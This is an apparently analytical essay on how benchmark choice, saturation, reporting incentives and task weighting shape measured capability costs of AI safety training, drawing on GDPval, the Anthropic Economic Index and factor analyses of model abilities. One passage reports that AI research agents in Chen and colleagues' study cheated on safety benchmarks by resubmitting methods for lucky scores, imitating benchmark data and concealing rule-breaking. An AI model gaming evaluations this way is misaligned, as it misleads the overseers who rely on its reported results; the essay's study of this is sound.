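Two teams can use the same benchmark and still run different tests. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 19.2% of MATH-500. Cai and colleagues report 67.4% for the Qwen2.5-7B chat model on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. A gap this large almost certainly reflects how the teams prompted the model and marked its answers. An agreed list of benchmarks would also need agreed prompts, length limits and marking rules.

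### Which benchmarks measure capability at all

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *Addition by Subtraction* counts it among five tests of general usefulness, and ABS-Align raised all four models' scores on it by 9 to 14 points. The average over all five tests rose for every model, but the average over the other four tests fell for three of the models.

| Model | Cost over five benchmarks | Cost without TruthfulQA |
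|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −2.1 | 0.3 |

Whether TruthfulQA belongs in a set of capability tasks depends on whether truthfulness is an ability or part of the good behaviour that safety training is supposed to produce. Chen and colleagues treat deception and unsupported claims as safety failures that training should correct, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues count truthfulness as a capability, along with performance on HHH, a test named after the qualities helpful, honest and harmless. If training makes a model more honest or harmless, the improvement can count as a capability gain on such a test and offset a loss elsewhere.

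### Nobody has a list of tasks to sample from

Testers have no list of everything that people might ask a language model to do, so they cannot sample tasks the way a pollster samples people from a register of voters.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices. They describe this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

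Earlier benchmarks had a narrower purpose. In the 1960s and 1970s, buyers compared computers by running standard programs on them, and the US government tested core functions such as file management before it bought a machine. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared datasets, with a referee to score the entries. These tests resembled the work people wanted done, so a better score was fairly direct evidence of a better machine. Raji and colleagues argue that later benchmarks kept the competition format but lost the connection to a particular job. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a collection of English language tests. Measuring general ability would require choosing tasks according to a theory of that ability, but these collections look like "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever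 data the makers could easily get.

The paper predates chat models, but its description fits several of the 23 benchmarks. AIME is a competition meant to rank school students, and researchers use its problems partly because they are available and easy to mark. None of the 23 tests translation, summarizing long documents, or long tasks that use software tools.

Because there is no agreed list of tasks, standard errors can account for the choice of questions within a benchmark but not for the choice of benchmarks. They therefore don't show how much the measured capability cost might change if researchers had included translation, for example.

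Even a study that aims only to detect damage, not to represent every task, depends on its choice of benchmarks, because safety training can damage abilities very unevenly. Cai and colleagues' Qwen model, for example, lost far more in mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues' three benchmarks would have shown the mathematics loss because they include GSM8K, but a team that tested only multiple-choice questions would have missed it.

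### Safety and performance each have many dimensions

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the relation between safety and performance among 18 basic unsolved problems. Performance can mean reasoning, learning from examples in the prompt, or working with images. Safety is often reduced to harmlessness, but it can also mean that a system is transparent, accepts correction, or behaves well in unfamiliar situations. Each kind of safety could trade off against each kind of performance. The ten kinds of misbehaviour and three capability benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study already make 30 combinations. Training that reduces deception may also have different side effects from training that blocks disguised harmful requests.

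The trade-offs also depend on where people use the model. Anwar and colleagues compare a model built to assist doctors with a general assistant that receives medical questions from the public. Refusing to discuss drug doses might make the doctors' model almost useless but the general assistant only a little worse. The problems also differ between agents that act on their own and assistants that answer questions, and between models that customers can train further and those they can only query. A single task set would have to ignore these differences or include separate tests for each setting.

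Anwar and colleagues avoid the term "alignment tax" and write of "safety-performance trade-offs" instead. They object that the term confuses alignment with safety. In their usage, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned system could still be dangerous, for example if the developer wanted it to be. They also object that "tax" suggests that accepting a loss of performance guarantees alignment in return. SafeChain training, for example, made LIMO-32B less capable but no safer.

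Anyone designing a common task set would need to answer several open questions: which metrics represent real use and work across different models and safety methods, whether the many trade-offs fall into a smaller number of clusters, how the trade-offs change with the setting, and whether better methods can remove them. The question about clusters matters most. If losses on a group of tasks always rose and fell together, one benchmark from each group would be enough, but otherwise no short list of benchmarks could represent the rest.

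The evidence on whether the trade-offs are unavoidable is mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, a training method that did better than standard RLHF on both safety and performance. They also cite work arguing that some conflict between the two is fundamental.

### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark becomes saturated when it can no longer separate the best models, usually because they all score near the top. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. In that analysis, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, as were 42.9% of those less than two years old, so a new benchmark may not stay useful for long.

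Saturation makes capability costs measured years apart hard to compare. Suppose that safety training reduces the odds of a correct answer by 40% on every item. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.) If all the items are equally hard, the measured cost still depends heavily on the baseline score:

| Baseline score | Score after training | Measured cost |
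|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 50.0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 80.0 | 70.6 | 9.4 |
| 95.0 | 91.9 | 3.1 |

A laboratory could use the same safety training and the same benchmark for three years and see the measured capability loss fall from 12.5 points to 3.1 just because its baseline models had improved. It might then conclude that safety training had become less harmful to capability. A benchmark that is too hard also hides losses.

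The ten papers include models with both very high and very low starting scores. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 92.8% on MATH-500. The Qwen model that Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained started at 3.3% on SimpleQA, so it could not have lost more than 3.3 points on that test.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. If the model has memorised the answers, its baseline score overstates its ability. Safety training that disrupts its recall of those answers could then lower the score without reducing that ability. None of the ten papers shows that this happened, but *EvalSafetyGap* cites several surveys warning that leaked questions can inflate scores.

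When benchmarks wear out, researchers replace or correct them, so new results can't be compared directly with old ones. In 2022, InstructGPT's largest losses were in reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, but none of the ten newer papers uses the benchmarks that measured them. When some of these papers report smaller losses, readers can't tell whether safety training has improved or researchers have stopped testing the tasks where performance fell most. To compare the old and new results, someone would have to run both sets of benchmarks on the same pairs of models.

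### What researchers gain from a small or large cost

Tice and colleagues write that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it has a low safety tax, which includes both lost capability and the trouble of adopting it. They describe their own method's tax as "minimal", with an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points on seven benchmarks. The largest average loss, calculated from the printed scores, is 4.6 points. In that version of the model, ARC-Easy fell from 85% to 74% and PIQA from 66% to 55%. These two benchmarks account for about two-thirds of the total loss, and without them the average loss would be 2.0 points. Tice and colleagues report every score and mention that results varied between benchmarks, so readers can judge whether "minimal" is fair.

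Researchers who propose a remedy have the opposite incentive, because a remedy looks more valuable when the problem is large. Xie and colleagues had each model rewrite safety data in its own words before training on it. Average accuracy after training was 30.2 points higher with the rewritten version of DirectRefusal, 21.2 higher with R1-ACT and 3.4 higher with STAR-1. The improvement was larger for datasets that had originally caused larger losses. If the team had tested only STAR-1, the remedy would have looked much less impressive.

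The choice of benchmarks can also account for most of a remedy's measured advantage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as an average percentage change over four safety tests and six capability tests. For Qwen, two stages of ordinary safety training gave an average gain of 34.0%, even though all six capability scores fell. One safety score, which rose from 16.0 to 65.8, contributed 31.1 of those 34.0 points. Their remedy raised the average gain to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that increase came from SimpleQA, where the score was 3.0% with the remedy and 0.5% without it. They warn readers to check the individual scores because the average combines very different benchmarks.

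That remedy protects abilities represented in a small set of reference data that the researchers choose. When they used only data about helpfulness, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA after one kind of safety training. With data about truthfulness it scored 3.2%, but it became slightly worse at following instructions. A team that picks reference data similar to its test data will therefore get better results than users with other needs would. Sun, Liu and colleagues similarly mixed mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems into their safety training, then tested the model in those three areas. Without these problems, accuracy was 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The loss they measured is therefore what remained after the extra practice made up for part of it.

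The papers document the incentives and the effects of benchmark choice, but they don't prove that anyone chose benchmarks to get a particular result. The pattern in the measured losses also has an innocent explanation, since researchers who find a large loss have good reason to look for a remedy. Sun, Liu and colleagues would have benefited from finding a large loss for STAR-1, a competing approach, but they measured a loss of only 2.5 to 4.6 points across three models.

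Selective reporting would be hard to detect from outside, because every published score could be accurate. Suppose safety training has no effect, but chance gives each of ten benchmark differences a typical error of 3 points. A team that reports only the five most favourable results will publish an average gain of about 2.2 points.

### Would a common task set help?

A common task set would make this kind of selection harder, because readers would notice a missing benchmark. It would also let them compare safety methods without guessing how much of the difference came from the tasks. The STAR-1 comparison shows that even one shared benchmark can rule out an explanation. A common set would be most useful for papers that claim to reduce the safety tax more than earlier methods, since those claims depend on a comparison.

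The main objection to an agreed task set is that people train for the tests they know they will face. Chen and colleagues observed this in their automated researchers, AI agents whose task was to raise scores on named safety benchmarks. They examined 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some concealed that they had broken a rule.

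Tuning for benchmarks in good faith can also distort the measured capability cost. Tice and colleagues trained their model mainly on DCLM, a collection of web text whose makers had tuned it on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. The version with the largest average loss fell by an average of 7.3 points on those four benchmarks and 1.0 on the other three. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding anything to data tuned this way may lower scores on the benchmarks used to tune it. Alternatively, those four benchmarks may just test the abilities that declined most. If Tice and colleagues are right, a standard task set would gradually make safety training seem to reduce capabilities more, because developers would tune their baseline models for those tests.

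Hidden tests are a partial answer. Chen and colleagues kept one safety benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour secret from the agents, and the top-ranked method improved scores on it in all ten cases. Organisers could do the same for capability benchmarks and regularly replace the questions. However, somebody has to keep the questions secret, and outsiders can't check a hidden test for errors. Replacing questions also brings back the problem of comparing results over time.

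Another objection is that a standard would impose one group's priorities on everyone. A set of mathematics and coding tasks wouldn't measure a decline in translation ability, so developers would have little reason to prevent one. Publishing every benchmark score separately would let readers apply their own weights, but it wouldn't help with tasks the set leaves out, and many readers would still look only at the average.

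The best compromise is probably a small common core of tests with fixed prompts and scoring rules, plus whatever tests suit each team's purpose. MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval could be a start, since Tice and colleagues and Chen and colleagues already use all three. These benchmarks are too narrow to support a claim that safety training has no capability cost, but they would let readers compare results between any two papers. Teams could guard against selective reporting by naming their additional benchmarks before running them.

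*SPQR* (2025), a recently proposed benchmark for models that generate images, scores safety, adherence to the prompt, image quality and robustness together. It found that harmless further training often maintained or improved adherence and quality while harmful output returned. Although the benchmark was designed to detect whether ordinary training weakens safety, the same scores could show which abilities a model loses in safety training.

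*EvalSafetyGap* notes that HarmBench and StrongREJECT have standardised parts of safety testing for language models. But in the literature it reviewed, it found no single protocol that covered several dimensions and that developers applied consistently to leading models. It recommends reporting capability, safe behaviour and openness to outside scrutiny separately rather than as one score.

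## Sorting tasks by what people use models for

A task taxonomy divides tasks into kinds and gives a reason for the division. The most obvious basis is what people use models for. If people ask a model to write emails twice as often as they ask it to translate, a loss in email writing should count twice as much as an equal loss in translation. The overall capability loss is then a weighted sum in which each task's weight is its share of real use. This would give researchers a better reason than habit for choosing benchmarks, but it first requires data on how people use models.

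### Three sources for the list

O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks that workers in each occupation perform, with survey ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) turned these ratings into task weights in *GDPval*. They divided each rating by its maximum (7 for frequency, 5 for importance, 100 for relevance), averaged the results for each task, and divided each task's average by the total for its occupation.

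Suppose an occupation has only two tasks. One is a rare emergency procedure, rated 1 for frequency, 5 for importance and 100 for relevance, which gives a score of 0.71. The other is routine, rated 6, 3 and 80, which gives a score of 0.75. Their weights are 49% and 51%. Importance affects the weights, but because each score averages the three ratings, a task that lives depend on may count for less than a routine one.

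Samples of real conversations show what people ask models to do, including unpaid tasks. However, how researchers turn a sample into a benchmark can change what the benchmark measures. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examined Chatbot Arena, where people write prompts and compare two models' replies, and Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena. They checked each benchmark for eight features of real interaction. Chatbot Arena got partial credit for four, including clarifying unclear requests and keeping track of earlier turns, while Arena-Hard got partial credit for one.

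The third source is professionals, who can supply tasks from their own jobs and judge the results. This approach comes closest to testing whether the work is good, but it's the most expensive.

### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they picked up to five occupations with the highest total wages, considering only those in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work. They used a language model to judge which tasks were digital and O*NET weights to calculate those tasks' share of the work. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full list, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes software developers, lawyers, nurses, private detectives and concierges.

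Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation. The median task in the full set takes a person four hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's, without being told which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

Wages determined which occupations were included, but every occupation counts equally because each has the same number of tasks. A loss on concierge tasks therefore counts as much as a loss on software development tasks. Anyone who wants to weight the results by wages or employment has to do so afterwards.

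GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on personal data. The model gets full instructions and one attempt, whereas a lawyer may have to find out what the client wants and then revise the draft. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Win rates also vary by file format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Different occupations use different formats, so the format itself may not have caused the gap.

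The 2026 conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues still covers the same number of sectors and occupations, but scores have risen. In 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on the public tasks. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

To measure capability cost with GDPval, a tester could compare the safety-trained model's work with the baseline model's instead of a human's. Patwardhan and colleagues mention replacing the human's work with that of stronger models to keep the test difficult. If ties counted as half a win, a score below 50% would indicate that the safety-trained model had lost capability. However, reviewing a model's work took an expert an average of 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages, so a single comparison on each of the 220 public tasks would cost about $19,000 in experts' time. With no ties, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage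 points, so a score of 45% would be hard to distinguish from 50%.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index describes what people do with Claude. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations sampled from 5 to 12 February, while the June edition (Anthropic, 2026) used continuous sampling, which makes the weights less dependent on the choice of week. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample would miss that peak if taken in February and greatly overstate the importance of tax over the year if taken in mid-April.

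Anthropic also sorted conversations into more than 30 kinds of output. The most common were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These shares cover Anthropic's chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, its programming tool, where the mix of outputs is different. The ten papers compared earlier used 23 benchmarks, none of which measures the quality of a report written by the model.

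Conversations can also be divided into work, coursework and personal use. A task list based on O*NET would miss personal use altogether. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If safety training had no effect on scores for personal conversations but lowered scores for all others by 6 points, the overall drop would be 3.9 points on weekdays and about 3 at weekends.

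The unit of counting can matter more than the categories. Among work conversations, those about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Counting by conversation gives an app and an explanation equal weight, but counting by token gives the app at least 15 times as much. Tokens are also a poor guide to importance. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

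The Index also covers only one company's customers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude's use but 4% of US jobs. Another company's customers may use its model differently, and neither group represents everyone who might want to use a model.

### A cost for whom?

The scores that Jiang and colleagues published show how much the population of users can matter. After training on WJ-40K, R1-7B lost an average of 5.33 points on the three benchmarks in mathematics and gained 2.80 on the three in coding. For a user who spends a share p of their work on mathematics and the rest on coding,

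cost = 5.33p − 2.80(1 − p)

The cost is zero when

p = 2.80 ÷ (5.33 + 2.80) = 0.344

A user whose work is more than about 34% mathematics therefore sees a net loss, and any other user sees a net gain.

| Share of mathematics | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.0 |
| 25% | −0.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 3.3 |

The plain average over all six benchmarks is also 1.3 points. That figure is right for someone who divides their work equally between mathematics and coding, although nobody chose that population on purpose. Anthropic's 30% for computer and mathematical occupations combines the two subjects, so it doesn't show which side of the break-even point Anthropic's customers fall on.

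R1-8B has no break-even point, because it lost points in both mathematics and coding after the same training. With SafeChain, R1-7B's break-even point rises to about 82% mathematics, because the model lost less in mathematics and gained more in coding.

The 34% figure also depends on treating coding as one task. R1-7B gained an average of 16.6 points on the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP but lost 24.8 points on LiveCodeBench's contest problems. If contest problems make up more than 40% of a user's coding, the coding gain becomes a loss, and no share of mathematics can produce a net gain.

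The doubtful HumanEval baseline matters even more. With the higher baseline that In and colleagues measured for R1-7B, the average coding gain of 2.8 points becomes a loss of 10.0 points, and there is no longer a break-even point.

A use-based estimate therefore applies to a particular population of users. A claim that WJ-40K lowers R1-7B's score by 1.3 points needs to specify who the users are and what kinds of mathematics and coding they do. Even then, an estimate for the average user may be wrong for nearly every individual user. A developer could instead publish the score for each category and let customers weight the scores by their own use, as long as the categories are narrow enough.

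### Tasks that people have stopped asking for

People mostly use models for things the models already do well. Sorting tasks by use could therefore seriously understate what safety training takes away, because users may stop asking for whatever a model refuses or does badly.

Suppose 10% of requests concern biology, and safety training lowers the model's score on them by 50 points without changing its other scores. Weighted by usage, its average score falls by 5 points. Some biologists then stop using the model because its answers are poor, and biology drops to 2% of requests. With weights from the new usage data, the measured fall is 1 point, although the model is just as bad at biology.

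The simplest remedy is to take the weights from usage before the safety training, or from users of the baseline model. That fails if an earlier model already refused the same requests, as most released models would have. A company could also count each refused request under its subject, because a list based on outputs may not include it under the task the user wanted.

Choosing tasks from the work people do, instead of from how they use models, avoids much of the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and usage patterns "lagging indicators", because people can take years to adopt a technology that already works. GDPval includes tasks whether or not people already use models for them. It also keeps tasks involving sex, alcohol, vulgar language and politics, because these subjects come up in fields such as film and law. These tasks might reveal refusals that a benchmark without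 them would miss. But GDPval excludes personal use and most occupations.

Surveys can also reveal demand that usage data don't show. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. The low use seems to reflect what people think the model can do, not how much management work they have. Respondents also reported that AI could do more of their work than the usage data indicated. The difference could include work the model refuses, but Anthropic offers other explanations, such as heavy users being overrepresented in the survey.

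### Who holds the usage data

The companies that sell the models hold most of the conversations, and protecting users' privacy is a good reason not to publish them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies' categories. Anthropic (2026) reports that it produced the measures in the January edition of its Economic Index by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. If Claude misclassifies some kinds of request, task weights based on those measures will be wrong too.

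Published shares are still useful, because a researcher can apply them to any set of benchmark scores without seeing the conversations. Public collections of conversations provide a partial check. WildBench, for example, draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations. O*NET and GDPval's 220 tasks are also public, so anyone can pay other experts to judge the results.

An outside check on the grading would be worthwhile because OpenAI both sells models and runs the benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 and found it agreed less with human experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. They cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses, and recommend human grading as the main method.

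### Weighting by consequences

How often people do a task doesn't show how much depends on it, so a taxonomy can also be based on consequences. It can weight each task by the harm or expense that a failure causes the people who rely on the model, or by how strongly a loss of capability on the task would tempt developers to weaken the safety training.

The first version needs an estimate of how much harm each failure does and how often someone catches it. GDPval gives each task a dollar value, calculated by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage. In the full set, the median value is $147 and the maximum is $32,029. If tasks were weighted by dollar value, the most valuable task would have about 6% of the total weight, compared with less than 0.1% if all tasks were weighted equally. But these values measure the cost of doing the work, not the harm a mistake would cause. Checking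 a dose may take a pharmacist only a minute, so the task would have a low dollar value even though a mistake could kill someone.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked experts to rate how bad GPT-5's failures were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Ratings like these would improve a capability-cost estimate, because safety training can change the kind of failure as well as the number. Refusing to diagnose a patient is much less dangerous than misdiagnosing them, but a model loses to the human expert either way, so switching from one to the other doesn't change its score.

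In the second version, the losses that matter most are those that would make a developer give up a safety technique, if Tice and colleagues are right that a low tax encourages its use. Nobody appears to have published a task set weighted this way. Building one would require data on how much revenue depends on each ability, how many customers would switch to a competitor after a loss, and whether a fallback model could keep them. Developers have some of this information but little reason to share it. Where customers pay by the token, token use might be a rough substitute. By that measure, developers would be more tempted to give up a technique that made a model worse at building apps than one that made it worse at giving explanations.

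The two versions can give very different weights to the same task. A charity's translators may depend heavily on a model but pay the developer very little, so their loss would have a large weight in the first version and almost none in the second. In cybersecurity, many customers would pay for the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block, so the developer may be strongly tempted to loosen those safeguards. A large weight for cybersecurity in the second version would indicate this pressure on the developer, but it wouldn't mean that users should get those abilities back.

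People will disagree about the stakes, and a researcher could choose weights that produce almost any result. One defence is to calculate how high the stakes would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 95% of a hospital's requests are for emails and 5% are for checks on drug doses, and safety training raises the score on emails by 1 point but lowers the score on checks by 8. Weighted by frequency alone, the result is a gain of 0.55 points. If a failed check matters 20 times as much as a failed email, the result is a loss of 3.6 points. The gain becomes a loss at a ratio of about 2.4, so the hospital only needs to judge whether a dosing error is more than 2.4 times as bad as a poor email.

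## Sorting tasks by the abilities they draw on

Weights based on use or consequences show how much a loss matters, but they don't help find it. A tester can run only some of the tasks that people care about, and has to assume that the others would give similar results. Sorting tasks by ability is meant to justify that assumption. If school word problems and contest problems draw on the same ability, a tester could measure the loss on one and skip the other.

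### Construct validity

Mathematical ability is a construct, meaning that testers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces construct validity to psychological testing and lists several ways to check whether a test measures its construct. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the ability, and content validity if its items cover all the important parts of that ability. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities.

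In a taxonomy of abilities, tasks in one class should behave alike, and differently from tasks in other classes. Giving the classes labels doesn't guarantee this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then checked how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different ones. The categories therefore carry some information, but a model's score on one coding benchmark predicts its mathematics scores almost as well as it predicts its other coding scores.

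This kind of agreement is about differences between models. For capability cost, tasks behave alike only if safety training lowers their scores together, which is a separate question.

### Factor analysis with five models

Suppose five models have these invented scores:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 65 |
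| D | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others. The correlations are 0.88 between knowledge and mathematics, 0.92 between knowledge and translation, and 0.97 between mathematics and translation. Factor analysis tries to account for such correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. With a single factor and scores rescaled to a common spread, the model is

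score on a test = loading × factor + part specific to that test

The loading measures how closely a test follows the factor. A test with a loading of 0.9 shares 0.9², or 81%, of its variance with the factor. Variance measures how much the scores differ between models.

Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. In this example the first component captures about 95%, so one number per model nearly reproduces the whole table. To decide how many factors or components to keep, researchers often run a parallel analysis, which compares the size of each factor or component with its counterpart in random data of the same shape.

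### What researchers have found across models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, examined 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this as the first use of such a factor model on language models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models, but a second statistical method produced much the same three groups.

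Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Newer analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

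| Source | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | one general, one smaller | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | three | nearly 80% by the first, about 97% together |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one | 75% |
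| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | one | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | one, and a second of borderline significance | about half by the first |

The percentages can't be ranked because they come from different methods and very different sets of tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests are parts of MMLU, so a shared format may have raised the correlations. With only five tests, the first component must capture at least a fifth of the variance, even if the tests are unrelated.

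Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the models tested. Epoch AI warns that scores will correlate strongly when the models span a wide range of release dates, since a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost anything. A general factor found in such data may mainly show that newer and larger models are better. This is useful for tracking progress, but less so for comparing a safety-trained model with its baseline, because the two are usually the same size and nearly the same age.

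### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number for general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which predicts scores with the formula

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability from there. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the overlaps between models are enough to place benchmarks that share few models on the same scale. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks.

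The method assumes that capability has only one dimension, so the index is not evidence that it does. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula still predicts well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

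Using the index to measure capability cost would put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, but it could make a loss in one ability look like a smaller loss in all of them. Suppose a model has an index of 1 on four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so that it scores 73% on all of them. Safety training then lowers its mathematics score to 50% and leaves the other three scores unchanged. The best-fitting index falls from 1 to about 0.72, which corresponds to 67% on every benchmark. That is a loss of about 6 points on each, whereas the model actually lost 23 points in mathematics and none elsewhere.

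Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly solves this problem. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculates each model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Comparing these domain indices before and after safety training would have revealed the loss in the example.

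The separate indices show that companies' models differ. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models have scored above their general index on software and below it on mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of it on mathematics. Epoch AI had earlier found the same pattern in its component analysis. The second component had positive weights for multi-step tasks and negative weights for vision and mathematics, which a colleague of the analyst recognised as Claude's profile.

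The analyst offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The difference could matter a great deal for safety training, because in a contingent world further training could damage one ability without damaging the others. The analyst takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world.

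### Abilities that rise together can fall separately

Return to the five invented models, and suppose that a developer gives model E safety training:

| Model E | Knowledge | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After safety training | 79 | 50 | 78 |
| Cost | 1 | 30 | 2 |

A tester who knew that one component explained 95% of the variance might have measured only knowledge and reported a drop of 1 point. They could not have detected the problem from the general factor afterwards. When the safety-trained version is added to the table as a sixth model, knowledge and mathematics still correlate at 0.77, and the first component still explains about 90% of the variance.

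The reason is visible in the equation for a single factor. When one model changes,

change in score = loading × change in factor + change in the specific part

A large general factor means that the first term accounts for most of the differences between models. It doesn't show which term will account for more of the change when a developer trains one model further. If safety training damages the general ability, scores will fall together in proportion to their loadings, and one good benchmark will be enough to measure the loss. If it acts on the parts specific to each test, the loss can differ from test to test.

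Even with a strong general factor, a model's score on a test can differ from the factor's prediction by more than many of the capability costs in the literature. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the standard deviation of a test (the typical distance of a model's score from the average) was about 20 points. With 66% of the variance explained, a typical score would still lie about 20 × √0.34, or 12 points, from the general factor's prediction.

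In real scores too, tests that correlate across models can change differently after safety training. GSM8K correlated at 0.62 to 0.80 with the nine tests drawn from MMLU across Ilić and Gignac's 591 models. Yet when Cai and colleagues safety-trained their Qwen model, it lost 0.8 points on MMLU and 66.8 on GSM8K. TruthfulQA correlated at 0.74 with MMLU across Burnell and colleagues' models and belonged to the same factor as GSM8K. But ABS-Align raised TruthfulQA scores on all four models, while the average of the other tests, including MMLU, fell on three.

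Burnell and colleagues' results contain a further example. They published scores on each factor for all 29 of their models, with zero as the average. The models include four sizes of GPT-3, each with an InstructGPT counterpart.

| GPT-3 → InstructGPT | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −2.22 → −2.02 | −0.51 → −4.00 | −0.57 → −0.54 |
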